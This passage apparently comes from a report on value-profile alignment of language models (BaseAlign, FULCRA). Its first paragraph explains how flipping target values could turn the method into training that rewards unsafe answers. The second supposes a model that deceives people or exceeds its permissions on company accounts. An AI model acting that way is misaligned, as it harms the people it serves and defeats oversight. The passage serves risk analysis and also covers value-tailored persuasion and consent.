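Yao and colleagues warn that BaseAlign could be used maliciously, which would require changing only the target and not the evaluator. Setting security, conformity, benevolence and universalism to −1 would probably reward unsafe answers, because unsafe answers in FULCRA tended to oppose those values. Some models resist prompts to reject benevolence or universalism, but training that changes their weights might remove that resistance.

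A target profile can be harmful without looking malicious. Some ordinary people rank power and achievement highest, but a model that acted on those priorities and had access to a company's accounts could do real damage. To measure this risk, researchers could train copies of one model toward different human profiles, give them the same tasks, and count how often each copy deceives someone or exceeds its permissions.

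Personal profiles create a risk even when the model behaves as intended. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that people are likely to find answers more persuasive when they match their values. A campaign that knew a voter put security first could present a new tax to her as protection and to her neighbour as fairness. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that no change to the method can remove this risk, because personalisation and persuasion depend on the same ability. They recommend telling users when a system has tailored content to their values.

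They also describe value profiles as sensitive personal data and say that responsible use requires informed consent that users can withdraw. Consent is easy to obtain when users fill in a questionnaire, but harder to enforce when a company can infer their profiles from past conversations, because they may never know the profiles exist.
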